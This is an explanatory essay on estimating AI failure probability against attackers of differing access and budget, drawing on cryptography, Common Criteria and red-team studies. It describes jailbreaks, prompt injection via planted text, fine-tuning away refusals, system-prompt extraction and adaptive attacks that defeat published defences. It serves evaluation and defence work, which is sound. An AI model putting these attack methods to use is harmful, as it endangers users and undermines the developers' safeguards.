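# How Attacker Access Levels Should Change Estimates of AI Failure Probability

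## What it means for a failure probability to depend on the attacker

An AI system fails when it does something its developers and users need it not to do, as when a customer-service assistant reveals a stranger's bank details or a car's camera misreads a road sign. The probability of failure depends on both the system and who supplies its inputs. Ordinary users send inputs that suit their work or curiosity, while an attacker searches for the rare input that causes a failure. The attacker's chance of finding one depends on their *access level* and *attack budget*. The access level is what the attacker can see, send and change in the system, ranging from planting text that the system will read to holding a copy of the model. The attack budget is the attempts, time, money, computing power and skill the attacker can use.

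Computer security has long rated protection by the effort needed to break it, traditionally called the "work factor". *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) points out that safety benchmarks for language models typically lack a comparable measure.

### Basic terms

A *failure event* is an outcome that the evaluator names in advance and then counts. For a car's camera, it might be mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit sign. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology of the US standards institute NIST, lists this error among the well-known results of tampering with images. For a chatbot, it might be giving usable instructions for making a nerve agent. Swearing at a customer is a different failure event with its own probability, and a single number covering both is of little use.

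The *natural failure rate* is the share of ordinary inputs, not chosen to cause failure, on which the system fails. A camera that misreads two of the 100,000 signs it passes on normal journeys has a natural failure rate of 0.002%.

Most attacks on language models are jailbreaks or prompt injections, which *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes by who is working against whom. In a *jailbreak*, the user works against the developer by getting the model to do what the developer trained it to refuse, for instance by presenting a request for dangerous instructions as research for a novel. In a *prompt injection*, an outsider works against the user by hiding instructions in material that an AI agent (a model that can take actions such as sending email) will read. For example, an instruction on a web page might get the agent to forward the user's inbox.

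*Safeguards* are measures developers take against misuse, such as refusal training, account bans, or a filter that checks each answer before the user sees it. Some safeguards are outside the model, so the relevant failures are those of the whole system. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "system" in this sense, to mean one or more models together with components such as a chat interface.

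*Weights* are the numbers inside a model that are adjusted in training and determine how it turns an input into an output. A *gradient*, calculated from the weights, shows how a small change to the input would change the output. An attacker who has the weights can use gradients to compute which rewordings are likely to weaken a refusal, while an attacker at a chat window has to guess. Researchers call access to the weights *white-box* access, and access to only the system's outputs *black-box* access.

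### An average and a maximum

To measure a natural failure rate, an evaluator draws inputs from ordinary use and takes an average:

natural failure rate = average, over ordinary inputs x, of P(fail | x)

P(fail | x) is itself a probability because a language model generates its words partly at random. The same query can get a thousand safe answers and then a harmful one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) gives a method for estimating this probability for any single query when it is too small to measure efficiently by repeating the query.

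An attacker does not draw inputs from ordinary use. Write a for the access level, b for the budget, and S(a, b) for the set of strategies open to someone who has both. A strategy is a whole plan: what to send first, how to revise it after a refusal, when to give up. The *conditional failure probability* belongs to the best of these plans:

P(fail | a, b) = maximum, over strategies s in S(a, b), of P(fail | s)

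Evaluators usually can't average the failure probability over the inputs that attackers typically send, because they have no prior knowledge of how likely each malicious input is. *An Epistemic Approach to the Formal Specification of Statistical Machine Learning* (2020) gives this as the reason for considering the worst case instead. Past attacks are a poor guide to these likelihoods, since attackers drop the ones that stop working.

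The average is also easier to estimate than the worst case. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) notes that a few hundred or a few thousand random samples often suffice for an average, whereas the worst case is usually intractable to compute, so evaluators have to approximate it. Random testing approximates it poorly. By the paper's arithmetic, if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing any failure, so they would almost never distinguish it from a system that never fails.

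Many published figures combine the two operations, averaging and taking a maximum. Under the common definition of robustness for image classifiers, which Carlini and colleagues set out, an evaluator finds the most damaging alteration of each natural image within a permitted size, then averages the resulting loss (a measure of error) over all the images. For a language model, the evaluator averages over a list of harmful requests and takes the maximum over ways of phrasing each one. The order matters. Suppose one attack works on half the requests and a second attack works on the other half. An evaluator who picks the single best attack for the whole list reports 50%, while one who picks the best attack for each request reports 100%. Carlini and colleagues recommend the second method because an attacker can switch attacks between requests.

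Ordinary training partly explains why the average and the maximum can be so far apart. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes standard training as choosing the weights that minimise the average loss over the training data. A very rare input adds little to that average, so training does little to correct the model's behaviour on it. *Adversarial training* instead minimises the average of the worst-case losses, but only for the kinds of alteration the developer included.

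### One system, several probabilities

Suppose a company uses an AI system to check invoices, and the system fails when it approves an invoice it should hold back. This happens on one in 100,000 ordinary invoices, always because one unusual reference format in the header makes the system approve whatever follows. An attacker who finds the format can print it on every fake invoice, and the system will then fail every time.

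If someone without that knowledge submits N ordinary invoices at random, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^N. The same system therefore yields all of these figures:

| Who supplies the invoices | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| An ordinary supplier, one invoice | 0.001% |
| Someone submitting 1,000 ordinary invoices | about 1% |
| Someone submitting 100,000 ordinary invoices | about 63% |
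| An attacker who can find the format, one invoice | 100% |

A test on 10,000 ordinary invoices would show no failures about nine times in ten. Whether an attacker can find the format depends largely on access. An outsider who posts paper invoices and waits weeks for payment learns very little from each attempt. An employee who can run the checker on test documents may try thousands of headers in an afternoon, and someone with the model's weights could use gradients to narrow the search.

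A second checker wrongly approves one invoice in 1,000, only because of random scanner faults unrelated to what is on the page. Its natural failure rate is a hundred times higher than the first checker's. But an attacker cannot trigger the faults, so a single fake invoice still gets through only 0.1% of the time, compared with 100% for the first checker. Ranking the two by natural failure rate would put them in the wrong order for a company worried about fraud.

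The natural rate is a lower bound on the failure probability an attacker can achieve, but not an upper bound. An attacker who can send ordinary inputs always has that option, so for the same failure event the maximum is never below the average.

In a real case from the board game Go, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacking programs could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. With less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, they won more than 97% of games against it at superhuman settings, and 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions before each move. The attackers play Go so badly that most amateurs beat them. They beat KataGo by luring it into a blunder over a large ring-shaped group of stones,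 a situation that training against itself had evidently not prepared it for.

The weakness was also hard to patch. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried three defences. Some stopped known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers. Go should be a favourable case for robustness, because the game is narrow and every opponent in training is trying to win, yet KataGo's record against strong players was almost no guide to how it would do against an opponent who had studied it.

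### Why more access cannot lower the true risk

Two attackers with equal budgets target the invoice checker. The first can only submit invoices, while the second can submit invoices and also has a copy of the weights. The second can ignore the weights and use any plan available to the first, so the second's best plan is at least as good as the first's.

In symbols, if access level a′ includes everything in a, then S(a, b) is a subset of S(a′, b). The maximum over a larger set cannot be smaller than the maximum over a part of it, so

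P(fail | a′, b) ≥ P(fail | a, b)

Researchers in the field commonly assume that an attacker with more access can do everything an attacker with less access can. *SoK* (2022), a survey of attacks on privacy in machine learning, describes white-box access as giving the attacker all the capabilities of black-box access and more. Carlini and colleagues note that robustness against white-box attackers therefore implies robustness against black-box attackers, but that the reverse does not hold. The same reasoning applies to the number of attempts, because an attacker allowed a thousand can stop after ten.

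The argument holds only under certain conditions, which evaluators sometimes overlook. Both attackers must face the same system and aim at the same failure event. If a developer lets outside testers use a version with the filters switched off, the testers are attacking a different system. The extra access must also add to the ordinary access rather than replace it. A thief who has stolen the weights but has no account on the live service can study the model but can't reach the company's customers, so the thief's access does not include an ordinary user's. Likewise, neither the ability to plant text on a web page nor the ability to type into a chat window includes the other. Finally, b must count only what the attacker has left after getting the access, because someone who spends everything on stealing the weights may have nothing left to use them with.

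### Measured rates are lower bounds

No test covers every strategy in S(a, b). Evaluators try a few attacks and report the best result, so the measured failure probability is a lower bound on the true one, leaving aside sampling error and scoring mistakes. Wang and colleagues say that their own attack gives a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, states formally that, for tasks with a fixed set of possible outputs, the attack success rate estimates vulnerability with respect to a fixed family of attacks. A better attack outside that family raises the risk without changing the estimate.

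The bound can be very loose. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which were originally reported to have near-zero attack success rates, and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Two of the defences protect agents from prompt injection, one by marking out trusted text and the other by repeating the user's instructions. A ready-made collection of attacks succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search that adjusted its attacks to the defence succeeded against the same defences more than 95% of the time.

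The true failure rate can't fall as an attacker gains more access, but measured rates can, because each is only a lower bound and we don't know how far it is below the true rate. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that a gradient attack on the small open model Qwen3-4B succeeded on 36% of harmful requests, while an attack that used only the model's replies succeeded on 98%. Someone with the weights could also have run the second attack, so 98% is the lower bound for both access levels.

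A low failure percentage can also mislead because it averages over many attacks, while an attacker who needs only one harmful answer can ignore the attempts that fail. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), an automated attacker worked on recent Anthropic models for days without a human expert. Opus 4.8 resisted 89% of the time even under the family of attacks that worked best against it. But the campaign still drew 1,315 harmful completions from Opus 4.8 and 620 from Fable 5, each confirmed by at least four of five judges.

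A test that finds no failures is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. *Obfuscated Gradients* notes that a defender has to show that no attack can succeed, while an attacker has to demonstrate only one that does. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), organised attempts to break models before release regularly miss failures, so organisations have to make decisions with only partial assurance.

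### Quoting a single failure rate

A fair objection is that the maximum describes an ideal attacker whom few systems will ever meet. Researchers disagree about how much weight this deserves. Nasr and colleagues deliberately give their attackers plenty of computing power because they are asking whether a defence works at all. They would not consider a defence truly secure if a cluster of graphics processors could overcome it in a day. Ehghaghi and colleagues reply, in effect, that the effort required deters real attackers. They imagine one model that writes a defamatory article at the first request and another that does so only at the tenth. With ten attempts allowed, both score 100%, although the second took ten times the effort.

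P(fail | a, b) can represent both views, as long as the evaluator states the budget b. Nasr and colleagues estimate the probability for a large b, while Ehghaghi and colleagues want the whole curve as b grows. Neither approach supports reporting an attack success rate without a budget.

The natural rate remains the right figure for some decisions. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that where attacks are very unlikely and errors under attack do little harm, giving up any ordinary accuracy for robustness may be unacceptable. A company that receives invoices only from a few trusted suppliers could reasonably judge the invented checker by its 0.001% failure rate, but a company that accepts invoices from anyone could not. Reporting only the 0.001% would hide the fraud risk from the second company, while reporting only the 100% might lead the first to scrap a checker that serves it well. A safety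 case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting) therefore needs to give the failure event, the access level and the budget alongside any figure for failure under attack.

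## How to describe what an attacker can see, send and change

Two evaluators can compare their estimates of P(fail | a, b) only if they define the access level a and the attack budget b in the same way. Cryptographers have been writing definitions like these the longest.

### Attack models in cryptography

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, an idea now called *Kerckhoffs's principle*. Designs leak through captured equipment and former staff, and an army can replace a key much faster than a whole system. Nasr and colleagues cite the principle as a reason to judge AI defences against attackers who adapt to each defence's design.

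Cryptographers grade attackers by what else they can get from the cipher. The weakest attacker only intercepts ciphertext (the scrambled message). In a *known-plaintext* attack, the attacker also has some of the original messages, as British codebreakers did in the Second World War when German weather reports followed predictable wording. In a *chosen-plaintext* attack, the attacker picks messages and sees them encrypted. The British did this by laying mines at chosen positions so that the Germans would send encrypted warnings about them.

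In a *chosen-ciphertext* attack, the attacker can also submit ciphertexts and learn something about how they decrypt. Very little feedback may be enough for the attack to succeed. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that some web servers revealed whether a decrypted message had the right format, and that an attacker could use this to decrypt a recorded session with about a million queries.

In the 1990s Mihir Bellare, Phillip Rogaway and others added the budget, in an approach called *concrete security*. The attacker plays a game against either the real cipher or an ideal random one and has to guess which it is. The attacker's *advantage* measures how much better than chance the guessing is:

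advantage = P(attacker answers "real" | real) − P(attacker answers "real" | ideal)

A security theorem gives an upper bound, ε(t, q), on the advantage of any attacker who runs for at most time t and makes at most q queries.

The number of queries can matter a great deal. Under a single key, a block cipher never turns two different inputs into the same output, whereas random outputs would sometimes coincide. An attacker who collects many outputs and sees no repeats therefore has reason to suspect that they came from the cipher. For a cipher with n-bit blocks, this clue gives the attacker an advantage of at most q(q − 1)/2^(n+1) after q queries. With 2^32 queries, the bound is about one half for 64-bit blocks (about 34 gigabytes of data) and about 3 × 10^−20 for 128-bit blocks.

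These are upper bounds, because they cover every attacker within the stated limits. AI evaluators have no comparable theorem for the safety of a large language model, and their tests give lower bounds. Evaluators can still copy the format by reporting the attacker's access, running time and number of queries with every figure.

### Scoring the effort an attack takes

Most commercial products have no security theorem either. Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smartcards and operating systems, has evaluators look for attacks and score the effort each one takes. They add up points for five factors, and the total is the *attack potential* needed to carry out the attack.

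| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 up to a day; 1 up to a week; 2 up to two weeks; 4 up to a month; rising to 19 beyond six months |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10; none means the attack cannot happen |
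| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several bespoke kinds 9 |

A total of 0–9 rates as Basic, 10–13 as Enhanced-Basic, 14–19 as Moderate, 20–24 as High, and 25 or more as Beyond High.

The standard works through the example of an attacker who guesses a colleague's PIN at an unguarded terminal. The PIN has four to six digits, with no repeated digits and no runs such as 7654. In the worst case it has four digits, which allows 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 possibilities, or 5,026 after subtracting the 14 runs. The terminal locks for an hour after six failures but resets its count every five minutes, so a careful attacker can make five guesses every five minutes, or 60 an hour. On average the attacker needs 2,513 guesses, which take about 42 hours.

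A layman can do this with standard equipment and public knowledge, so those three factors score 0. The 42 hours score 1 for elapsed time, and the access, which the standard describes as easy, scores another 1. By the table the total is 2, although the standard prints 1 and calls the attack too weak to rate as Basic. A strict evaluator could object that access is "easy" only when it is needed for less than a day, so 42 hours would make the window moderate and the total 5. All three totals fall in the Basic band, so the PIN gives very little protection whichever is used. But the differences show how much the points depend on judgement, and the standard describes them as "not mathematically proven".

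Attack potential also differs from P(fail | a, b), the probability that an attacker with a given budget succeeds, because it measures the budget that a successful attack required. An evaluator of an AI system can use attack potential to decide which budgets are worth testing.

Two other features carry over well to AI. The Common Criteria method treats the factors as partly interchangeable, since an expert may need less time, and a freely distributed tool may let a layman do an expert's work. Smartcard evaluators use a variant that has different point values and rates finding an attack separately from using it (GlobalPlatform, 2026). This distinction matters for jailbreaks because a specialist may need weeks to find one, but anyone who reads about it afterwards can paste it in within a minute.

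### White, grey and black boxes

Machine learning researchers usually describe attackers as white-box, grey-box or black-box. Early work on fooling image classifiers could also limit the attacker precisely, typically by allowing each pixel to change by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255 (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*). Researchers almost never limit the text an attacker may send to a language model, because any input might produce a harmful answer. Definitions of these attacks therefore have to rely more on what the attacker can see and how much the attacker can spend.

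The current NIST taxonomy (Vassilev et al., 2025) separates an attacker's capabilities from the attacker's knowledge. For predictive AI, which classifies things or makes predictions, it lists six capabilities: the ability to query the model, and control over some of the training data, the labels on that data, the model's parameters, the inputs at the time of use, and the source code.

The labels white-box, grey-box and black-box describe how much an attacker knows about the system. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including its training data, and a black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how it works. A grey-box attacker is anywhere in between, and might know the architecture but not the weights, or the weights but not the training data.

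Nasr and colleagues define access levels differently from NIST. Their white-box attacker has the model's architecture, weights and internal states, and can compute gradients. Someone who downloads an open model without its training data is therefore a white-box attacker by their definition but a grey-box attacker by NIST's.

They also split black-box access by whether the attacker sees only the finished text or also sees *output scores*, the numbers from which the model picks each next token (a word or part of a word). Two refusals can look identical even when the model was much closer to complying with one of the prompts. An attacker who sees the scores can keep the more promising prompt and build on it.

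Other researchers use the labels differently again:

- For *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), black-box means seeing text replies only, with no view of the *system prompt* (the standing instructions that the builder of an application places ahead of the user's messages).
- For *TASO* (2025), a black-box attacker also receives log probabilities, a form of output score, for the likeliest tokens.
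- For *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (2025), a grey-box attacker can query the model, knows how its developer fine-tuned it (trained it further for a particular use), and holds similar data.
- For *Invisible Hands* (2025), a grey-box attacker knows the architecture and can flip bits of the weights in the computer's memory without knowing their values.

A reader could not tell from the word "grey-box" alone that the first of those two attackers only observes, while the second alters the model.

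The term "white-box" is ambiguous in the same way. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in a survey of jailbreaks also titled *SoK*, give their white-box attacker the weights and gradients but rule out fine-tuning. Rando and colleagues explain that the older definition left out fine-tuning because it would make attacking an image classifier trivial, since the attacker could train the model to be wrong. But fine-tuning away a language model's refusals helps someone who wants dangerous information and does not mind if the model gets worse at other things. An estimate therefore has to state separately whether the attacker can read the weights and whether the attacker can change them.

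### Carrying security games over to language models

In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) try to adapt cryptographers' security games to language models. Four on/off settings determine whether the attacker can see the model, add to its training data, query it before the final attempt, and choose the *context*. The context is whatever the application supplies alongside the user's prompt, such as a system prompt or a retrieved document.

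The game starts with the model's training, which includes the attacker's additions if the rules allow them. The attacker then studies whatever the switches permit and submits a prompt, with a context if permitted. The attacker wins if the model's response breaks φ, the rule that defines acceptable responses. The game disallows trivial wins, such as training the model to say that elephants can fly and then asking it whether they can.

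A companion game, called completeness, measures how the system behaves when nobody interferes with it. If the system gives an acceptable response with probability at least p in that game, then

advantage = P(attacker wins) − (1 − p)

With p = 0.99 and an attacker who wins 60% of the time, the advantage is 0.60 − (1 − 0.99) = 0.59. Subtracting 1 − p excludes failures that would happen without an attacker, but it can also exclude some that an attacker causes. The definition requires the system to reach p on prompts from any efficient procedure that draws on the world's data without seeing the model, including one that copies published jailbreaks, so 1 − p is not the natural failure rate. If a system falls for those jailbreaks, its p would be low, and a real attacker's calculated advantage would be small.

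Villa and colleagues state that their games leave out grey-box attackers, which excludes much of the partial access that commercial services allow. No switch lets an attacker see output scores without seeing the whole model, or know a system prompt without being able to choose it. When the attacker cannot choose the context, the full game leaves the context empty, so the game cannot represent an ordinary user facing a company's hidden system prompt. The attacker also always writes the prompt, which rules out prompt injection, where an honest user writes it.

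The games also don't give the attacker a concrete budget with separate limits on t and q. They allow any attacker whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial. Villa and colleagues say that nobody can implement φ as a program, so an evaluator needs a human or automated judge in its place. An evaluator can use the framework as a checklist of abilities to switch on or off, but cannot yet get a failure probability from it.

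### The access ladder

The six access levels below cover that middle ground. An *API* is an interface that lets a program, rather than a person typing, query the model.

| Access level | Sees | Sends | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text | Often nothing, or only what the agent does as a result | Text in a web page, email or file that an agent will read | Nothing |
| Chat only | Replies and refusals | Messages typed by hand | Nothing |
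| Automated API | Replies and refusals | Scripted queries in large numbers | Nothing, or minor settings such as how random the replies are |
| Extended API | Replies, plus output scores in some services | Scripted queries | The system prompt in some services |
| Fine-tuning API | Replies from the retrained model | Training examples | The weights, indirectly and within the provider's rules |
| Full weights | Weights, internal states and gradients | Anything | Anything in the attacker's own copy |

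The levels overlap with the list of attackers in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026). The list separates people who send prompts from people who submit many queries and use the replies to optimise them, and it treats people who control outside content or supply fine-tuning data as further types. It also includes people who tamper with the original training data, people who tamper with the software supply chain, and insiders. The ladder omits these last three because they can change the system before anyone tests it, or hold several levels of access at once. A company that worries about them needs to describe them separately.

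An attacker using an automated API sends the model the same kind of text as one using chat, but a script can send in an hour what would take a person weeks. The two are also attacking different systems if the company's chat product has a system prompt and filters that its API lacks.

At the highest access level, the attacker has a copy of the model, which they may have downloaded if the developer published it or stolen if the developer meant to keep it. How the model was obtained affects how many people reach this level, but not what they can do with the copy.

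### Why the levels are only partly ordered

Attackers in cryptography are easy to rank because each can do everything the weaker ones can. Attackers on AI systems can only partly be ranked this way. They form a *partial order*, in which some pairs have no clear ranking.

An attacker with automated API access can normally send anything a person could type into the same system, and an API that also returns output scores allows everything the plain API does. Output scores let an attacker measure how close the model came to complying, and control of the system prompt lets an attacker rewrite the model's standing instructions. These two kinds of access share a rung, but having one does not give an attacker the other. A fine-tuning API may provide neither. The bit-flipping attacker in *Invisible Hands* changes weights without reading them.

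Planted text does not fit neatly into the ranking of access levels. It ranks lowest because the attacker typically sees so little, but it reaches other people's accounts. An evaluator therefore cannot treat a failure rate measured through a fine-tuning API as an upper bound for prompt injection.

Real attackers also combine levels. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang describe one who starts as an ordinary user, poisons a public web page, waits for an agent to retrieve it, and uses the agent's behaviour to gain further access. An attacker who holds two access levels, a and a′, does at least as well as with either alone:

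P(fail | a and a′, b) ≥ the larger of P(fail | a, b) and P(fail | a′, b)

Two kinds of access together can make failure much more likely than either alone, because some plans need both. An attacker who can only post a web page has to guess what wording will sway an agent, but one who also has an account with the same agent can try a hundred versions in private and post the best one. Anyone can open an account with most public services, so an evaluator who tests planted text without letting the attacker practice first usually assumes an unrealistically weak attacker.

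### Knowledge is separate from access

Suppose two people have identical accounts with a company's chatbot, and one has read its system prompt on an internet forum. Both can see, send and change the same things, but the one who read the prompt also knows which topics it forbids and how it words the exceptions. *Just Ask* (2026) studies how an attacker might gain this knowledge. The attacker starts with an ordinary chat API, knows only that a language model is behind it, and tries to recover the system prompt by asking. If this works, the attacker knows more but has the same level of access.

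If k stands for what the attacker knows at the start, the quantity to estimate is P(fail | a, k, b). The shorter P(fail | a, b) can be used safely only when everyone agrees on k. Without a specified k, a maximum over every possible plan would include one that happens to contain the exact text of the secret system prompt. Cryptographers exclude such plans by drawing the key at random after the attacker has fixed a plan. An AI evaluator can get much the same effect by choosing testers who have never seen the prompt.

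The Common Criteria points illustrate how much a leak can matter. An attack that takes an expert (6 points) up to a week (1), with easy access (1), standard equipment (0) and sensitive knowledge of the product (7), totals 15 points, which rates as Moderate. If that knowledge appears on a public website, the product is unchanged, but the 7 points disappear and the total falls to 8, which rates as Basic.

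Hashemi Natanzi and Tang judge that a leaked system prompt may do little harm if it contains only general guidance, but that one containing passwords or security rules can let an attacker bypass them. They advise developers to assume that attackers can recover system prompts, which applies Kerckhoffs's principle to chatbots. A sensible default for evaluators is therefore to assume that the attacker knows the system prompt unless the developer can show good reason to think otherwise.

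### A form for describing the attacker

A good description can be short. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026) gives the attacker one text prompt and rules out follow-up messages, changes to the system instructions or sampling settings, and any view of the model's internal states. Another evaluator could reproduce those conditions from the description alone. The attacker in *Just Ask* faces "practical rate limits and cost constraints", which an evaluator would have to turn into numbers before estimating a probability.

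The form used here has six fields:

- *Access* gives the level or levels on the ladder, and names the exact system they apply to.
- *Knowledge* lists what the attacker knows before starting, including what has leaked.
- *Budget* gives attempts, time, money, computing power and skill as numbers where possible. It separates the work of finding an attack from the work of using it.
- *Goal* is the failure event, worded so that two judges would usually agree on whether it happened.
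- *Chance of being caught* says how likely the defender is to notice an attempt, and what happens then.
- *Who plausibly fits* names the kinds of people who match the other five fields.

Common Criteria supports keeping the sixth field separate from the budget. It notes that a strongly motivated attacker may gather more skill and equipment, but that motivation is hard to convert into a probability of attack except at the extremes. The first five fields define the conditional failure probability, and the sixth helps a company decide how concerned to be about that probability.

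Here is the form for an invented attacker. A company has replaced its invoice checker with an AI agent that reads emailed invoices and approves them or holds them for a clerk.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Access | Planted text, in invoices emailed to the company. Also an ordinary API account with the provider of the agent's underlying model, for rehearsal |
| Knowledge | The model's name, from the software vendor's advertising. Not the system prompt or the approval rules |
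| Budget | To find an attack: two weeks, $500 and 2,000 rehearsal queries by one proficient person. To use it: three invoices |
| Goal | The agent approves a false invoice for up to $20,000 without referring it to a clerk |
| Chance of being caught | 30% for each invoice the agent holds, after which the company blocks the sender. Close to zero during rehearsal |
| Who plausibly fits | A small-time invoice fraudster, or a supplier in a dispute with the company |

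The fifth field can change the estimate considerably. Suppose that each invoice has a 20% chance of approval, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of three invoices is approved would then be 1 − 0.8^3, or about 49%. But the fraudster can send another invoice only if the agent holds the last one (80%) and the clerk misses the fraud (70%), a 56% chance. The chance of success is therefore 0.2 × (1 + 0.56 + 0.56^2), or about 37%. With no limit on the number of invoices, the fraudster would be certain to succeed eventually without the clerk, but would have only about a 45% chance with the clerk checking. The clerk doesn't protect the company during rehearsal, because the clerk never sees those attempts.

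The completed form also describes the test. The evaluator gives a proficient tester two weeks, $500 and 2,000 queries to the underlying model without the company's system prompt. The tester then sends three invoices to a copy of the real agent. The evaluator would need a second form and test for a former employee who remembers the approval rules, even if the access and budget were the same.

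## How to measure failure on ordinary inputs, and what that leaves out

An estimate of failure under attack needs a baseline, which is the same system's natural failure rate for the same failure event. The baseline shows how much of the measured failure would have happened without an attacker.

### Counting failures

The direct way to measure the baseline is to count failures on a random sample of ordinary inputs. A good system often produces none at all, which does not mean that its failure rate is zero. The *rule of three* converts such a result into an upper bound. If the system fails with probability p on each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5% when

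p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. No failures in 3,000 trials therefore supports a 95% upper bound of about 0.1%. If the true rate were higher, a clean run would happen less than one time in twenty. A single failure in 3,000 trials would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

The trials have to be independent. An evaluator who tests 100 rewordings of each of 30 requests has run 3,000 trials. But if the system tends to fail on every rewording of a request or on none, the test gives little more information than 30 trials, which can only show that the failure rate is below about 10%. Missed failures also weaken the bound. If the judge notices only half of the failures, the bound for 3,000 trials with no recorded failures doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%.

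The bound also covers only inputs like those in the test. The first invoice checker, which fails on one ordinary invoice in 100,000, will usually process 10,000 invoices without an error, and the rule of three then gives an upper bound of 0.03%. That bound is correct for ordinary suppliers, but it doesn't apply to a fraudster who prints the bad header on every invoice.

Estimating a failure rate by counting failures takes more trials as the target rate falls. Bounding the rate at one in a million takes three million trials without a failure. A service that failed at that rate while answering a billion queries a day would still fail 1,000 times a day.

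### Forecasting failures at deployment scale

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict the failures of a large deployment from a test too small to contain any. They start with the *elicitation probability*, P(fail | x), which is the chance that a particular query x produces a failure. If a model refuses a query 999 times in 1,000 and fails once, the query will probably look safe to someone who tries it once, but its elicitation probability is about 0.1%. An evaluator can estimate this probability by sampling many answers to the same query. If the failure is one exact piece of text, the evaluator can instead calculate the probability from the model's output scores, without any sampling.

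Much of the risk in a deployment comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, so the method forecasts how high these will go as more queries arrive:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of every query in the test set.
2. Convert each one into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
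4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, read off the score there, and convert it back with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)). This is the forecast for the worst of n queries.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the far tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues expect their scores to follow the Gumbel shape, which makes the relationship in step 3 approximately linear.

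Suppose that among 1,000 test queries, the tenth-highest elicitation probability is 10^−6 and the highest is 10^−4. These mark roughly the top 1% and the top 0.1% of queries, so a tenfold increase in rarity has reduced the exponent from 6 to 4. A straight line in step 3 means that each further tenfold increase also multiplies the exponent by two thirds. The exponent is then about 2.67 for the worst of 10,000 queries and 1.78 for the worst of 100,000, which gives forecasts of about 0.2% and 1.7%. The worst query in a deployment of 100,000 would therefore cause a failure about once in 60 tries, compared with once in 10,000 for the worst test query.

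Jones and colleagues use the same tail to forecast how many queries would fail routinely, and to forecast the *aggregate risk*. This is the chance of at least one failure when each of n queries gets a single answer:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The aggregate risk can be high although no single query is dangerous, because small chances add up over many queries.

To test the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 of the requests to predict the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others, on two Claude models and the base models behind them. The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time,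 compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

Some of the forecasts were far off. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were off by no more than one power of ten, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other wordings. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and counted any that contained the key information. The average error in that test was only 0.17 powers of ten, and the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

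The method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution and that the ten highest test scores already lie in the far tail. Jones and colleagues checked the method only on deployments up to a thousand times the size of the test. The requests in their main experiment were attempts at misuse, but nobody revised them in response to the target's refusals. The forecast therefore suits a population of users who keep sending the same kinds of requests, but it does not cover an attacker who learns from each refusal, which Jones and colleagues leave to later work.

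### Failures too rare to sample

The forecast also depends on near misses. The first invoice checker has none, because an ordinary invoice without the bad header has no chance of being wrongly approved. A small test would give an elicitation probability of zero for every invoice, so there would be no trend to extrapolate. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) study failures like this one, which depend on a rare input rather than on chance in the output. They call the task of estimating how likely such failures are *low-probability estimation*.

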